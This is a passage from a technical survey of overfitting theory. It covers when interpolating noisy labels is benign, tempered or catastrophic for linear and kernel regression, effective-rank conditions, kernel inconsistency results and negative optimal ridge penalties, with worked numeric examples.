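A design can also stop being harmless as n grows. For the tail of 10,000 directions, the expression is 10/n + n/10,000. It falls from 0.11 at n = 100 to 0.063 at n = 316, then rises back to 0.11 at n = 1,000, where the calculation from κ gives 0.12. Beyond the minimum, the tail has too few directions for the amount of noise. A fixed spectrum with finitely many directions is therefore harmless only for a range of n. The noise error can go to zero only if the data have infinitely many directions or gain new ones as n grows.

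### Which spectra qualify

Bartlett and colleagues analyze the infinite-dimensional case for a fixed spectrum λ_k = k^(−α)(log(k + 1))^(−β). The spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, where r_k grows like k log k, just fast enough for k*/n to go to zero. If α > 1, r_k grows like k/(α − 1), so k* is proportional to n and the noise error can't vanish. If α < 1, or α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the total variance is infinite.

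In that range, k*/n and n/R_{k*} both shrink in proportion to 1/log n, so increasing the sample from a thousand cases to a million only halves the noise error. Such a spectrum is benign in the limit, but the improvement is too slow for most analysts to notice.

The conditions are much easier to meet in finite dimension. Suppose the eigenvalues are e^(−k/τ) + ε for k up to p. Without ε, they decay so fast that r_k stays bounded. Adding ε gives the spectrum a flat tail. Bartlett and colleagues prove that these spectra are benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total variance εp that ε adds is small compared with n but not exponentially small in n. They describe this added variance as a little isotropic noise in the features, such as independent measurement error of equal size in each one.

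For n = 100, p = 10,000, τ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the added component has a total variance of 1. Taking b = 1 for illustration gives k* = 4 and R_{k*} of about 6,600, so the theorem's expression is 0.055. The calculation from κ gives 0.042. If εp were e⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, about 105 exponentially decaying directions would still have eigenvalues well above those in the tail, which is more than the number of cases, so the condition would fail. The small eigenvalues must also be roughly equal if p is not much larger than n, but they can be uneven if p is very large. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that harmless interpolation typically occurs with a large but finite number of dimensions, and that the infinite case is unusual.

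A minimum-norm fit can look benign in a plot without meeting the condition for harmless interpolation. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, fit 2,000 cosines to noisy samples of cos(3x) at 60 points and label the result benign. They divide the m-th cosine by m, a feature scaling like that of Hogg and Villar, so the minimum-norm curve follows the signal and fits the noise with high frequencies. But the variances then fall like 1/m², which makes r_k close to k, so the first k at which r_k reaches bn is at least about n. For independent features with these variances, the previous section's formulas give a noise error of about σ². The plot shows that the interpolator recovers the signal, but it doesn't show that the noise error would vanish with more data.

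### A sharper bound on the signal error

The signal bound of Bartlett and colleagues does not account for which directions the target depends on. In the long-tail design with n = 100, r_0 is 20. For a target that depends on a single strong direction, the bound with its constant set to 1 is therefore √0.2, or about 45%, of the target's variance, while the calculation from κ gave about 1%. Their matching worst-case lower bound shows that some target must be estimated badly when r_0 is much larger than n log r_0, but not that every target is.

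Tsigler and Bartlett replace it with a bound that uses the individual coefficients. For ridge regression with penalty δ, and δ = 0 for interpolation, the signal error is at most a constant times

Σ_{i>k} λ_iθ_i² + ((δ + T_k)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i.

The leading term is the error from learning none of the part of the target that lies in the tail. The rest is the usual error of ridge regression on the strong directions, with a total penalty of δ + T_k. For the single strong direction above, the expression gives (10/100)² = 0.01, close to the calculated 0.011. As long as the tail is long enough, this ridge error shrinks like 1/n², while the older bound shrinks like 1/√n.

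The penalty enters the noise error in the same way. The bound becomes k/n + nΣ_{i>k}λ_i²/(δ + T_k)², and r_k becomes (δ + T_k)/λ_{k+1}. In the design with 100 tail directions, a penalty of 10 raises r₁₀ from 100 to 200. With its constant again set to 1, the bound is then 0.35, compared with 0.25 earlier.

A tail can also provide too much regularisation, and a negative δ then cancels part of it. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the best penalty is negative if the noise is weak, the target has little in the tail, and the effective rank jumps to far above n. In the long-tail design, δ = −5 halves the total penalty on the strong directions. By the formulas from the previous section, the noise error rises from 0.098σ² to 0.14σ², while the signal error falls from 1.1% to 0.3% of the target's variance. If that variance is 100σ², the excess risk drops from about 1.2σ² to 0.4σ². If the variance equals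 σ², the negative penalty increases the excess risk. A penalty below about −8 could make XXᵀ + δI singular.

### Dependent and heavy-tailed features

Tsigler and Bartlett drop the independence assumption, which kernel features violate, from the upper bounds. Instead, they assume directly that, with high probability, the largest eigenvalue of the tail matrix, including any penalty, is at most a constant times the smallest. Independence was needed to prove this condition. Their lower bound for noise still assumes independent components, and their lower bound for signal averages over random signs of the true coefficients, so the upper bounds may be too pessimistic for some dependent features.

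A large r_k alone does not guarantee a well-behaved tail matrix. Multiplying each feature vector from any sub-Gaussian distribution by √2 or 0, with equal probability, leaves the covariance unchanged, and therefore also r_k and R_k. But nearly every training set then contains a case whose features are all zero, which makes XXᵀ singular. The diagonal entries of the tail matrix are the squared lengths of the cases' tail vectors, and its eigenvalues are spread at least as widely as these entries. Tsigler and Bartlett show that, for sub-Gaussian features, it is nearly sufficient that r_k is large and no case has a tail vector much shorter than average.

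They also find that the features need not be sub-Gaussian. If the tail vectors have similar lengths and slightly more than four moments, and a modified effective rank is large compared with n, the tail matrix is still well behaved. But the guarantee is weaker. With eight moments, for example, the failure probability can be of order 1/n instead of exponentially small.

Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, argues that harmless interpolation does not depend on concentration, assuming only that no projection of the standardised features is too likely to fall near a single point. The proof does not support this conclusion. It requires ‖Xt‖ to be bounded away from zero for every unit vector t in p dimensions, which is impossible for p greater than n because X has a null space. In Shang's own example, the features are again sub-Gaussian, and the stated probability that the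 bound holds is below 5% at n = 100. For the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the better-supported conclusion is that interpolation can tolerate heavy tails but not wide variation in the lengths of the tail vectors. For the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that Gaussian and non-Gaussian features can give very different results.

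### When the linear model is wrong

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the expected label is exactly a linear function of the features. When it isn't, the error of the best linear predictor acts as noise that depends on the features. Shamir constructed an example of this kind in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2023). Tsigler and Bartlett acknowledge that their results fail in this example even though the tail matrix is well behaved.

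A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the tail is so long that the tail matrix is nearly diagonal, with entries d_i equal to the squared lengths of the tail vectors. The interpolator's coefficients θ on the strong features then minimise

Σ (y_i − x_iᵀθ)²/d_i + ‖θ‖²,

where x_i now contains only the strong features of case i. Cases with short tail vectors therefore get more weight. If the linear model is correct, the weights make no difference in large samples, since every weighting leads to the same coefficients.

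Suppose the only strong feature s is a coin flip, +1 or −1. Half the cases have d_i = 5 and the label 0, and the other half have d_i = 15 and the label 2s. The best linear predictor is s, with a coefficient of 1. The interpolator's coefficient approaches (0/5 + 2/15)/(1/5 + 1/15) = 0.5, so its excess risk approaches 0.25 as the number of cases grows. This happens even though the largest squared tail length is only three times the smallest, which keeps the eigenvalues of the tail matrix within a constant factor of each other. An analyst who doubts the linear model should therefore check whether the cases' tail vectors differ in length and whether the pattern of the labels changes with that length.

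### Rare training sets with very large errors

The expected excess risk is an average over training sets, so it can be low even when the risk is very high for a few of them. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, calculate how often the risk of the minimum-norm fit is far above its typical value. They assume independent features of equal variance with a continuous distribution. The noise error for a given training set is then σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

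As in the derivation of the double descent curve, this trace is the sum of 1/D_i², where D_i is the distance from training row i to the span of the other rows. The residual has p − n + 1 dimensions, so the probability that D_i is below a small number t is of order t^(p−n+1). A single row this close to the span of the others pushes the noise error above σ²/t². For fixed n and p, the probability that the noise error exceeds a very large multiple x of σ² therefore falls like x^(−(p−n+1)/2), which is a power law and so slower than the exponential decline of a Gaussian's tails. At p = n + 1 the exponent is 1 and the average is infinite, consistent with the exact formula for equal variances. At p = n + 2 the average is finite, but doubling x reduces the probability by a factor of only 2.8.

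Zhu and Lu also let n and p grow together at a fixed ratio other than 1. The probability that the interpolator's risk exceeds its typical value by any fixed amount then shrinks like exp(−c n log n), with c = |p/n − 1|/2. For ridge regression with a penalty proportional to n, this probability shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c′n²) for some positive c′. A single eigenvalue s of XXᵀ near zero adds σ²/s to the interpolator's noise error but at most σ²/(4δ) to that of ridge regression. Large errors in ridge regression therefore require many eigenvalues to be unusual at once, which is far less likely. Zhu and Lu prove a similar lower bound for every linear rule that fits the labels exactly, so choosing a different linear interpolator doesn't remove the problem.

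Both probabilities are tiny in large samples, so the practical danger is mostly near the interpolation threshold. For Gaussian features and n = 100, the standard deviation of the noise error across training sets is about 2σ² at p = 110 and 0.02σ² at p = 200. The power-law exponent rises from 5.5 at p = 110 to 50.5 at p = 200 and 450.5 at p = 1,000. Zhu and Lu do not cover unequal spectra, but in their setting fitted noise does the least harm on average when p is far above n, and those fits are also the least fragile.

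## How the spectrum decides the fate of kernel interpolation

The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖) both correspond to infinitely many features, so they have the same nominal complexity. Yet when they interpolate noisy labels at random inputs in a low dimension, the Gaussian kernel's error grows without limit as n increases, while the Laplace kernel's levels off.

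*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies prediction methods by the limit of their expected excess risk as n grows and the data distribution stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a finite positive level, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For classification, catastrophic means that the error rate tends to that of random guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training case, is tempered, since its excess risk tends to σ². Regression with p = n random features is catastrophic.

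### Deriving the three regimes

The noise error of an interpolator is σ²df₂/(n − df₂), so its regime depends on how n − df₂ compares with n as n grows. In terms of the captured fractions c_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), which add up to n,

n − df₂ = Σ c_i(1 − c_i).

This sum equals −κ times the derivative of df₁(κ), so if κ falls by 1%, df₁ rises by 1% of n − df₂. This gives the noise error for common spectra with almost no calculation.

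For a power-law spectrum, λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, about κ^(−1/α) eigenvalues exceed κ, and df₁ is a constant multiple of that number. A 1% fall in κ therefore raises df₁ by (1/α)%. Since df₁ = n, it follows that n − df₂ = n/α, and the noise error is (α − 1)σ² for any large n. Mallinar and colleagues obtain the same limit from two integrals whose complicated parts cancel, and they suspect there is a simpler derivation.

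For an exponential spectrum, λ_i = e^(−i/τ), the number of eigenvalues above κ is about τ log(1/κ). A 1% fall in κ adds τ/100 to df₁, however large n is. So n − df₂ is about τ, and the noise error is σ²(n/τ − 1), which grows linearly with n.

| Spectrum | n − df₂ | Noise error ÷ σ², n = 100 | Noise error ÷ σ², n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1.1) | n/1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| i^(−2) | n/2 | 1 | 1 |
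| i^(−4) | n/4 | 3 | 3 |
| e^(−i/10) | 10 | 9 | 99 |

The noise error goes to zero as α approaches 1. Benign behaviour requires eigenvalues that decay more slowly than any such power law, as at the boundary that Bartlett and colleagues found. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel with this kind of spectrum in a fixed dimension.

For a fixed target that the kernel can represent, the signal error does not change the classification, because κ goes to zero as n grows and the fit recovers each coefficient. The limit therefore depends on the noise. A fixed penalty δ > 0 makes all of these kernels benign, because it keeps κ at or above δ/n, and the eigenvalues after the n-th fall faster than δ/n.

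*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a general test based on the effective rank r_k. It shows that overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a finite positive limit, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. This answers a question that Mallinar and colleagues had left open. For a power-law spectrum the limit is α − 1, which is exactly the noise error in units of σ². For the exponential spectrum r_k stays near τ, so the ratio grows without bound. The inequality behind the catastrophic case is loose at moderate sample sizes. At n = 100 and τ = 10 it guarantees a noise error of at least 0.84σ², while the value in the table is 9σ².

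For inputs in d dimensions, the Laplace kernel's eigenvalues fall like i^(−(d+1)/d). The exponent exceeds 1 by 1/d, so the noise error should tend to σ²/d. The ReLU neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks with ReLU activations, has the same decay for inputs on a sphere. For the Gaussian kernel, Mallinar and colleagues give a decay like exp(−i^(2/d)). The argument used for the exponential spectrum then gives a noise error that eventually grows like n^(2/d). Doubling n doubles the error when d = 2, but raises it by only 15% when d = 10.

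### Experiments on kernels and networks

Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions by fitting pure-noise labels with variance 1 at inputs drawn uniformly from spheres, running each setting 100 times. The error levelled off for interpolation with the Laplace kernel and diverged for interpolation with the Gaussian kernel, but a penalty of 0.1 made the Gaussian kernel's error fall towards zero. In a separate test with 10,000 independent Gaussian features and an exact power-law spectrum, the test error at n = 1,024 was close to ασ². This includes the new label's noise variance, σ², so the excess error was close to (α − 1)σ².

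The Laplace kernel's excess risk fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as predicted, although it was unclear whether it approached σ²/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel had a lower error at a given n and began to diverge later. On a sphere of dimension 1,000, it showed no divergence with up to a million cases. The n^(2/d) rule explains why, since going from a thousand cases to a million at d = 1,000 multiplies n^(2/d) by only 1.014. A kernel can thus be catastrophic in the limit but show no sign of it in any dataset of practical size.

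The neural networks trained to interpolation were tempered. One experiment trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, to distinguish photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles after a share of the training labels had been flipped. The error on correctly labelled test images rose with the share of flipped labels and approached a nonzero level as n grew. Across the classification experiments, the plot of test error against the share of flipped labels approached a line of slope one, so flipping 10% of the labels would add about 10 percentage points to the test error. Even a three-layer network learning only a constant function on a sphere in ten dimensions did not become benign with up to 360,000 cases.

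Early-stopped ResNets trained to tell 0 from 1 in street-number photographs approached zero test error despite the flipped labels, while the same networks trained to interpolation did not. In a regression experiment, a smaller network came close to the best possible test error early in training. Its test error began to rise once its training error fell below the noise variance, the point where it must start fitting noise. These results agree with the kernel theory, where early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty.

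The network results are empirical and come from datasets of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks trained on other tasks would be benign or catastrophic. The kernel formula also does not explain why networks pass on the full rate of label noise in classification (a slope of one), when it predicts that Laplace and ReLU kernels pass on only a fraction 1/d of the noise variance in regression.

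### Why interpolation fails in a fixed dimension

The spectral derivation treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. Other work proves without this assumption that kernel interpolation is inconsistent, meaning that its excess risk does not tend to zero.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, prove that minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension. The result holds for every bandwidth, the length scale over which the kernel decays, even if the analyst chooses it after seeing the labels. With n training points in d dimensions, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart. If the bandwidth is at least comparable to this distance, the interpolant is too smooth to return from a noisy label to the target within a much shorter distance. It is therefore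 wrong in a ball of volume about 1/n around each noisy point, and n such balls fill a fixed share of the space. If the bandwidth is much smaller, the interpolant consists of narrow bumps at the training points and is close to zero elsewhere, so it misses the signal.

The exponential spectrum gives a simple version of this trade-off if τ stands in for the bandwidth, with a larger τ meaning a narrower kernel. With u = n/τ, the equation for κ gives a noise error of σ²(u/(1 − e^(−u)) − 1), and the fit misses a fraction e^(−u) of the strongest direction's coefficient. If the target lies entirely in that direction and n = 100, then τ = 1,000 gives a noise error of only 0.05σ² but a signal error of 86% of the target's variance. With τ = 100 the errors are 0.58σ² and 21%, and with τ = 33 they are about 2.2σ² and 1%. Both errors depend on n and τ only through n/τ, so adding data and retuning the bandwidth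 gives the same possible pairs of errors, and no bandwidth brings both to zero.

Later results cover more kernels, and many concern Sobolev spaces, where a function's norm measures the size of its derivatives up to some order s. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2. Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, proves inconsistency at any bandwidth below 1 for s between d/2 and 3d/4, which includes the Laplace kernel in every dimension above 2. Since the eigenvalues of such kernels fall like i^(−2s/d), this range corresponds to α between 1 and 1.5, where the Gaussian-feature formula predicts a noise error below σ²/2. The proof therefore covers the kernels for which fitting the noise should do the least harm. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are also inconsistent, but his proof cannot extend to s ≥ d, because there the norm of the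 interpolant depends on the closest pair of training points rather than the average spacing.

In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022), Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit rule out benign overfitting for an important class of kernels that depend only on x − x′. Their result assumes inputs at fixed positions and holds for any nonzero target and any bandwidth.

*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on smoothness for inputs on a sphere and kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs. It also shows that the failure doesn't require exact interpolation. For Buchholz's range of s, an estimator fails if its training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's. This covers gradient descent that stops too late and ridge regression with too small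 a penalty.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to norms that don't measure derivatives by their squares, and to every interpolator whose norm is within a factor γ of the smallest possible. Its lower bound on the error shrinks as γ grows. In three dimensions, with a norm based on squared derivatives up to second order, the bound is proportional to γ^(−6), so doubling γ lowers it 64-fold. The theorem therefore does not rule out harmless interpolators with much larger norms.

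None of these theorems distinguishes tempered from catastrophic overfitting, and the constants in their lower bounds are not explicit. If noise adds σ²/d to the Laplace kernel's error, interpolation in 100 dimensions is inconsistent, but the added error is only 1% of σ². Mean squared error is also a lenient criterion. According to *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025), minimum-norm interpolation with a bounded kernel is always inconsistent in certain slightly stronger norms. An interpolator can therefore predict well on average but be unreliable when its finer variation matters.

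### Why it can succeed when the dimension grows

Most positive results for kernels let the dimension d grow with n. According to Rakhlin and Zhai, *Just Interpolate* by Liang and Rakhlin found that kernel interpolation can do well when n is comparable to d, and its bounds extend to the Laplace kernel. Later work by Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai, and by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, studies sample sizes that grow as other powers of d.

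The spectrum reconciles these results with the inconsistency theorems. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a kernel that depends only on the inner product has the same eigenvalue for all directions of the same polynomial degree. For large d, there are about d directions of degree 1, d²/2 of degree 2 and d³/6 of degree 3. Suppose a kernel has only these three degrees, each with a total variance of 1. Solving the equation for κ gives the following values.

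| d | n | Captured fraction, degree 1 | Captured fraction, degree 2 | Noise error ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | d^1.5 = 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | d^1.5 = 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 100 | d²/2 = 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | d²/2 = 50,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

When n = d^1.5, the sample is much larger than the degree-1 block and much smaller than the degree-2 block. The degree-1 directions are few and strong, and the higher degrees form a long flat tail that absorbs the noise. The gap between the blocks widens as d grows, so the noise error goes to zero. When n matches the size of the degree-2 block, the fit captures 38% of every direction in that block, and the noise error stays near 0.17σ² however large d is. The error can therefore rise and fall several times as n passes through successive blocks. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai describe this multiple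 descent, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed's learning curves on a sphere in 24 dimensions have the same shape.

In a fixed dimension, the gaps close as n grows. The ratio of each block's size to the previous block's starts near d/2 but approaches 1 at high degrees. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the blocks contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on directions. At n = 10,000, the relevant block has about 200 directions, only 2% of n, so no large gap remains. The spectrum therefore declines smoothly, and the power-law calculation applies.

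For a single dataset, the position of n relative to the blocks is a more useful guide than either limit. With 1,000 cases in 100 dimensions, the calculation gives a noise error of 0.12σ², regardless of what the error would be with a billion cases.

When high dimension makes noise harmless, the fit also loses part of the signal. In the second row of the table, the fit captures only 1% of each degree-2 direction, so it would miss nearly all of a quadratic target. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, prove that in high dimensions, kernels that treat all input directions alike are inconsistent unless the target is close to a low-degree polynomial.

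### Kernels built to interpolate harmlessly

Haas and colleagues show that an analyst can add the missing tail by hand, so high dimension isn't essential. They take an ordinary kernel and add ρ times a second kernel that is 1 when its two inputs are equal and drops to nearly zero within a tiny distance. As long as no two training points are that close together, the narrow kernel contributes almost exactly ρ times the identity matrix at the training points. The n equations for the fit are then those of ridge regression with penalty ρ. A new input is almost never that close to a training point, so the narrow kernel contributes almost nothing to its prediction. The fitted function follows ridge regression nearly everywhere, with a thin spike through each noisy label.

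The tiny random columns that acted like a ridge penalty earlier work by the same mechanism, but here there are infinitely many features. A kernel of bandwidth γ in d dimensions spreads its variance over roughly γ^(−d) directions. There are about n²/2 pairs among n random points, and each pair is closer than γ with probability of order γ^d. Keeping all pairs apart therefore requires more than about n² directions, while a long tail only needs more than n. Haas and colleagues let γ shrink slightly faster than n^(−2/d) for this reason. If ρ also shrinks, but slowly enough, the interpolator is consistent in any fixed dimension. With suitable choices, it learns a target in a Sobolev space at the best possible rate, up to a factor of log² n.

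The kernel has to change with n, because for fixed values of ρ and γ a large enough sample would exhaust the tail, and the inconsistency theorems would apply again. This is consistent with those theorems, because the spikes have very large derivatives and so violate the bound on the norm. Two kernels can define the same Sobolev space and still differ greatly in how well their interpolants predict, so the smoothness class alone does not determine whether interpolation is harmless at a given n.

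Haas and colleagues also built the spikes into a neural network by adding a rapid sine wave, with an amplitude of about 0.014, to its ReLU activation function. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly and predicted badly, while the modified one interpolated them and came close to the best possible test error. This small experiment is a proof of concept, and other amplitudes and frequencies did worse. The construction has no practical advantage over ridge regression, whose predictions it copies. Its value is theoretical, since it shows that interpolation by itself need not worsen predictions, whatever the dimension.

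### How far to trust the Gaussian-feature theory

In one dimension, we can check exactly how the dependence between a kernel's features changes the noise error. As n grows, interpolation with the Laplace kernel on a line approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points, which has a noise error of 2σ²/3, as calculated earlier. The formula (α − 1)σ² with α = 2 gives σ², so the theory predicts the right regime but overstates the noise error by 50%.

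The positions of the inputs can change the regime. When n training points are evenly spaced on a circle, waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of n take identical values at those points. If the kernel depends only on the distance between points, the interpolant divides each sampled wave among these matching waves in proportion to their eigenvalues, with shares that add up to 1. The noise variance in that wave is multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, which is at most 1. The total noise error therefore cannot exceed σ², even for the Gaussian kernel, for which the theory predicts divergence. The theory assumes random inputs, so this result does not refute it, but it shows that a kernel's catastrophic behavior depends on irregular spacing as well as on the spectrum.

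In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) replace the Gaussian features with independent sub-Gaussian ones. They prove that power-law spectra still give tempered overfitting, and that exponential spectra give an excess risk that grows at least in proportion to n. These results don't require Gaussian features, but they argue that independence is essential. Their proof of tempered overfitting needs the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to stay comparable to nλ_n. In their simulations with cosine or sine features, which are uncorrelated but dependent, this eigenvalue fell far below nλ_n.

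They also report a counterexample. On a two-dimensional disc, the Laplace kernel was tempered, but the error of a ReLU neural tangent kernel kept growing with n, even though they cite a power-law spectrum for it. They conclude that Mallinar and colleagues may have been too optimistic about power laws.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The power law for the ReLU kernel holds for inputs on the unit sphere. Inside a disc, the inner product of two inputs stays strictly between −1 and 1, where the formula that Cheng and colleagues use is smooth, so the eigenvalues may fall much faster than on the sphere. The growing error would then be what the theory predicts. In their own experiment with the Laplace kernel on a line, the test error stayed bounded, which also shows that a vanishing smallest eigenvalue does not imply catastrophic overfitting. Their point about the proofs is still valid,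 because a power-law spectrum alone has not been enough to prove tempered overfitting for dependent features.

The theory has stronger support in high dimensions, from the theorems and experiments of Misiakiewicz and Saeed. Proofs remain hardest for very small penalties. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) analyses kernel regression for models that learn to remove noise from data. At moderate penalties, a linear kernel can replace the original one, and the nonlinear part only adds to the penalty. The error bounds for this replacement become uninformative once the penalty falls below about d^(−1/6), so they do not cover interpolation.

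## Where the target lies in the spectrum

An estimator's "complexity" can mean how much label noise it passes on to new predictions or how hard a particular target is for it to learn. The effective dimension df₂ and the effective ranks r_k and R_k measure only the effect of noise, because they do not depend on the target. A fit can therefore have a noise error near zero and still do worse than predicting zero for every case.

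### A fixed budget of learnability

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, treat kernel regression as a competition between directions. When a function f with mean square 1 labels the training cases, its learnability is the average, over new inputs x, of f(x) times the fitted value at x. For direction i of the spectrum, learnability equals the captured fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ). The error on any such f is at least (1 − learnability)².

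An interpolator's captured fractions add up to n, as noted earlier. Simon and colleagues prove a more general conservation law: for every training set, the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated functions add up to exactly n. This holds because the learnabilities are the diagonal entries of the same projection in a different basis, and changing the basis leaves the trace unchanged. Each training case therefore adds one unit of learnability, and the spectrum determines how it is divided among the directions. Raising one eigenvalue increases the learnability of its own direction and can only lower that of the others, so no kernel is good at every target.

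Each additional case adds one unit to the sum of the captured fractions. This unit is divided among the directions in proportion to c(1 − c), where c is the fraction of a direction captured so far, so directions that are half captured gain the most. In the long-tail design, with ten strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, 99% of the unit from the 101st case is spread across the weak directions.

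Simon and colleagues use the budget to show that some simple rules take impractically many training cases to learn. Suppose each input consists of 21 yes-or-no answers and the target is whether the number of yeses is odd. For a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs, at least 2²⁰ other functions are no harder to learn, so the target's learnability with n training cases is at most about n/2²⁰. Reducing the error to a quarter of the target's variance takes at least 524,288 cases, which is a quarter of all possible inputs.

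The conservation law is exact. The error formulas that go with it treat features as if they were independent, the same approximation used to derive κ. Simon and colleagues call this step nonrigorous, but the formulas' predictions agreed well with results from kernel regression and trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs.

### One design, two targets

At n = 100, where κ is 0.109, the fit captures 90% of each strong direction and 0.9% of each weak one. The table covers two noise-free targets of variance 1, one in a single strong direction and the other in a single weak one.

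| n | Noise error ÷ σ² | Signal error, strong target | Signal error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 1.08 |
| 300 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |

The parameters, the spectrum and the noise error are the same for both targets, but at n = 100 their signal errors differ a hundredfold. Predicting zero would give an error of 1, and on the weak target the interpolator does worse than that until it has about 300 cases. At n = 100 the fit misses 0.98 of the weak target's variance, and this missed part acts like label noise, adding another 0.10 to the error.

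They show that, with very few cases, ridgeless error rises with n for every direction whose variance is below Σλ_i²/(2Σλ_i). That threshold is 0.25 here, far above the variance of the weak directions. This increase differs from double descent because it doesn't require a peak at p = n and can occur with any spectrum that has small enough eigenvalues.

Most real targets lie partly in the strong directions and partly in the tail. If 90% of the target's variance is in the strong directions and 10% in the tail, the signal error at n = 100 is 0.117, and the tail accounts for 0.108 of it.

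### A complexity measure that includes the target

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, propose a measure called the effective span dimension, which depends on the target as well as the spectrum. They start from a simplified problem in which the analyst observes the signal in each direction separately, with noise variance σ²/n. The effective span dimension is the smallest k for which the target's variance outside the k strongest directions is at most kσ²/n. They prove that, over all targets with an effective span dimension of at most k, the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve is a constant multiple of kσ²/n.

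For n = 100 and σ² = 1, the strong target in the table has an effective span dimension of at most 10. A target in one of the weaker tail directions has an effective span dimension of 100, which corresponds to an error of order 1, about the same as predicting zero. Effective dimensions, effective ranks and degrees of freedom based on the inputs alone are the same for both targets.

But the measure uses only the order of the eigenvalues, not their sizes. If the long tail is replaced by 100 directions of variance 0.1, the strong target still scores at most 10, although the interpolator's noise error rises from 0.098σ² to 10.1σ². The effective span dimension therefore describes how hard the target is under a given ordering of directions, but not how noise affects an interpolator. Computing it also requires knowing the target, so Huang and colleagues offer it as a tool for theory. They mainly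 use it to study kernels that change during training. In a model where gradient descent learns the eigenvalues while the eigenvectors stay fixed, they prove that training can lower the target's effective span dimension.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Classical results on ridge regression favor a positive penalty. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that, when p is less than n, some positive penalty always beats least squares. Dobriban and Wager later extended the case for a positive penalty to p > n, for coefficients that point in a random direction. Whatever the covariance of the features, the best penalty is then δ = pσ²/r², where r² is the squared length of θ*.

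Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found data that behave differently. They predicted ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from the activity of their liver genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly did best in cross-validation. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as good as the best for four others. With only 64 rats, cross-validation can't distinguish a zero penalty from a small positive one, but it does show that removing the penalty did little harm.

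They attribute this to the target lying mostly in high-variance directions, while the many low-variance directions already supply a penalty. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) expresses the best explicit penalty as the penalty the useful features need minus the penalty the useless features supply. In the long-tail design, the ten strong features need 10σ²/r² and the tail supplies 10, so the difference is negative when r² exceeds σ². The next table gives the actual optimum at n = 100, calculated from κ.

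| Target | Its variance ÷ σ² | Best δ | Excess risk ÷ σ², δ = 0 | Excess risk ÷ σ², best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong directions | 0.1 | 90 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Strong directions | 2.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Strong directions | 100 | −6.5 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| Tail | 1 | very large | 1.18 | 1.00 |

For the strong targets, subtraction gives 90, −5.2 and −9.9. The result is accurate for the weakest signal but too low for the others, because subtraction assumes an infinite tail. With 10,000 tail directions, lowering the penalty also increases the noise in the tail.

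Kobak and colleagues simulated a similar case with 64 observations of up to 1,000 equally correlated features, a target along the strongest direction and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. The best penalty turned negative at about 600 features and reached −150 at 1,000. The formulas based on κ also give an optimum near −150, but it lowers the excess risk only from 0.257σ² to 0.243σ², so a strongly negative optimal penalty can reduce risk very little.

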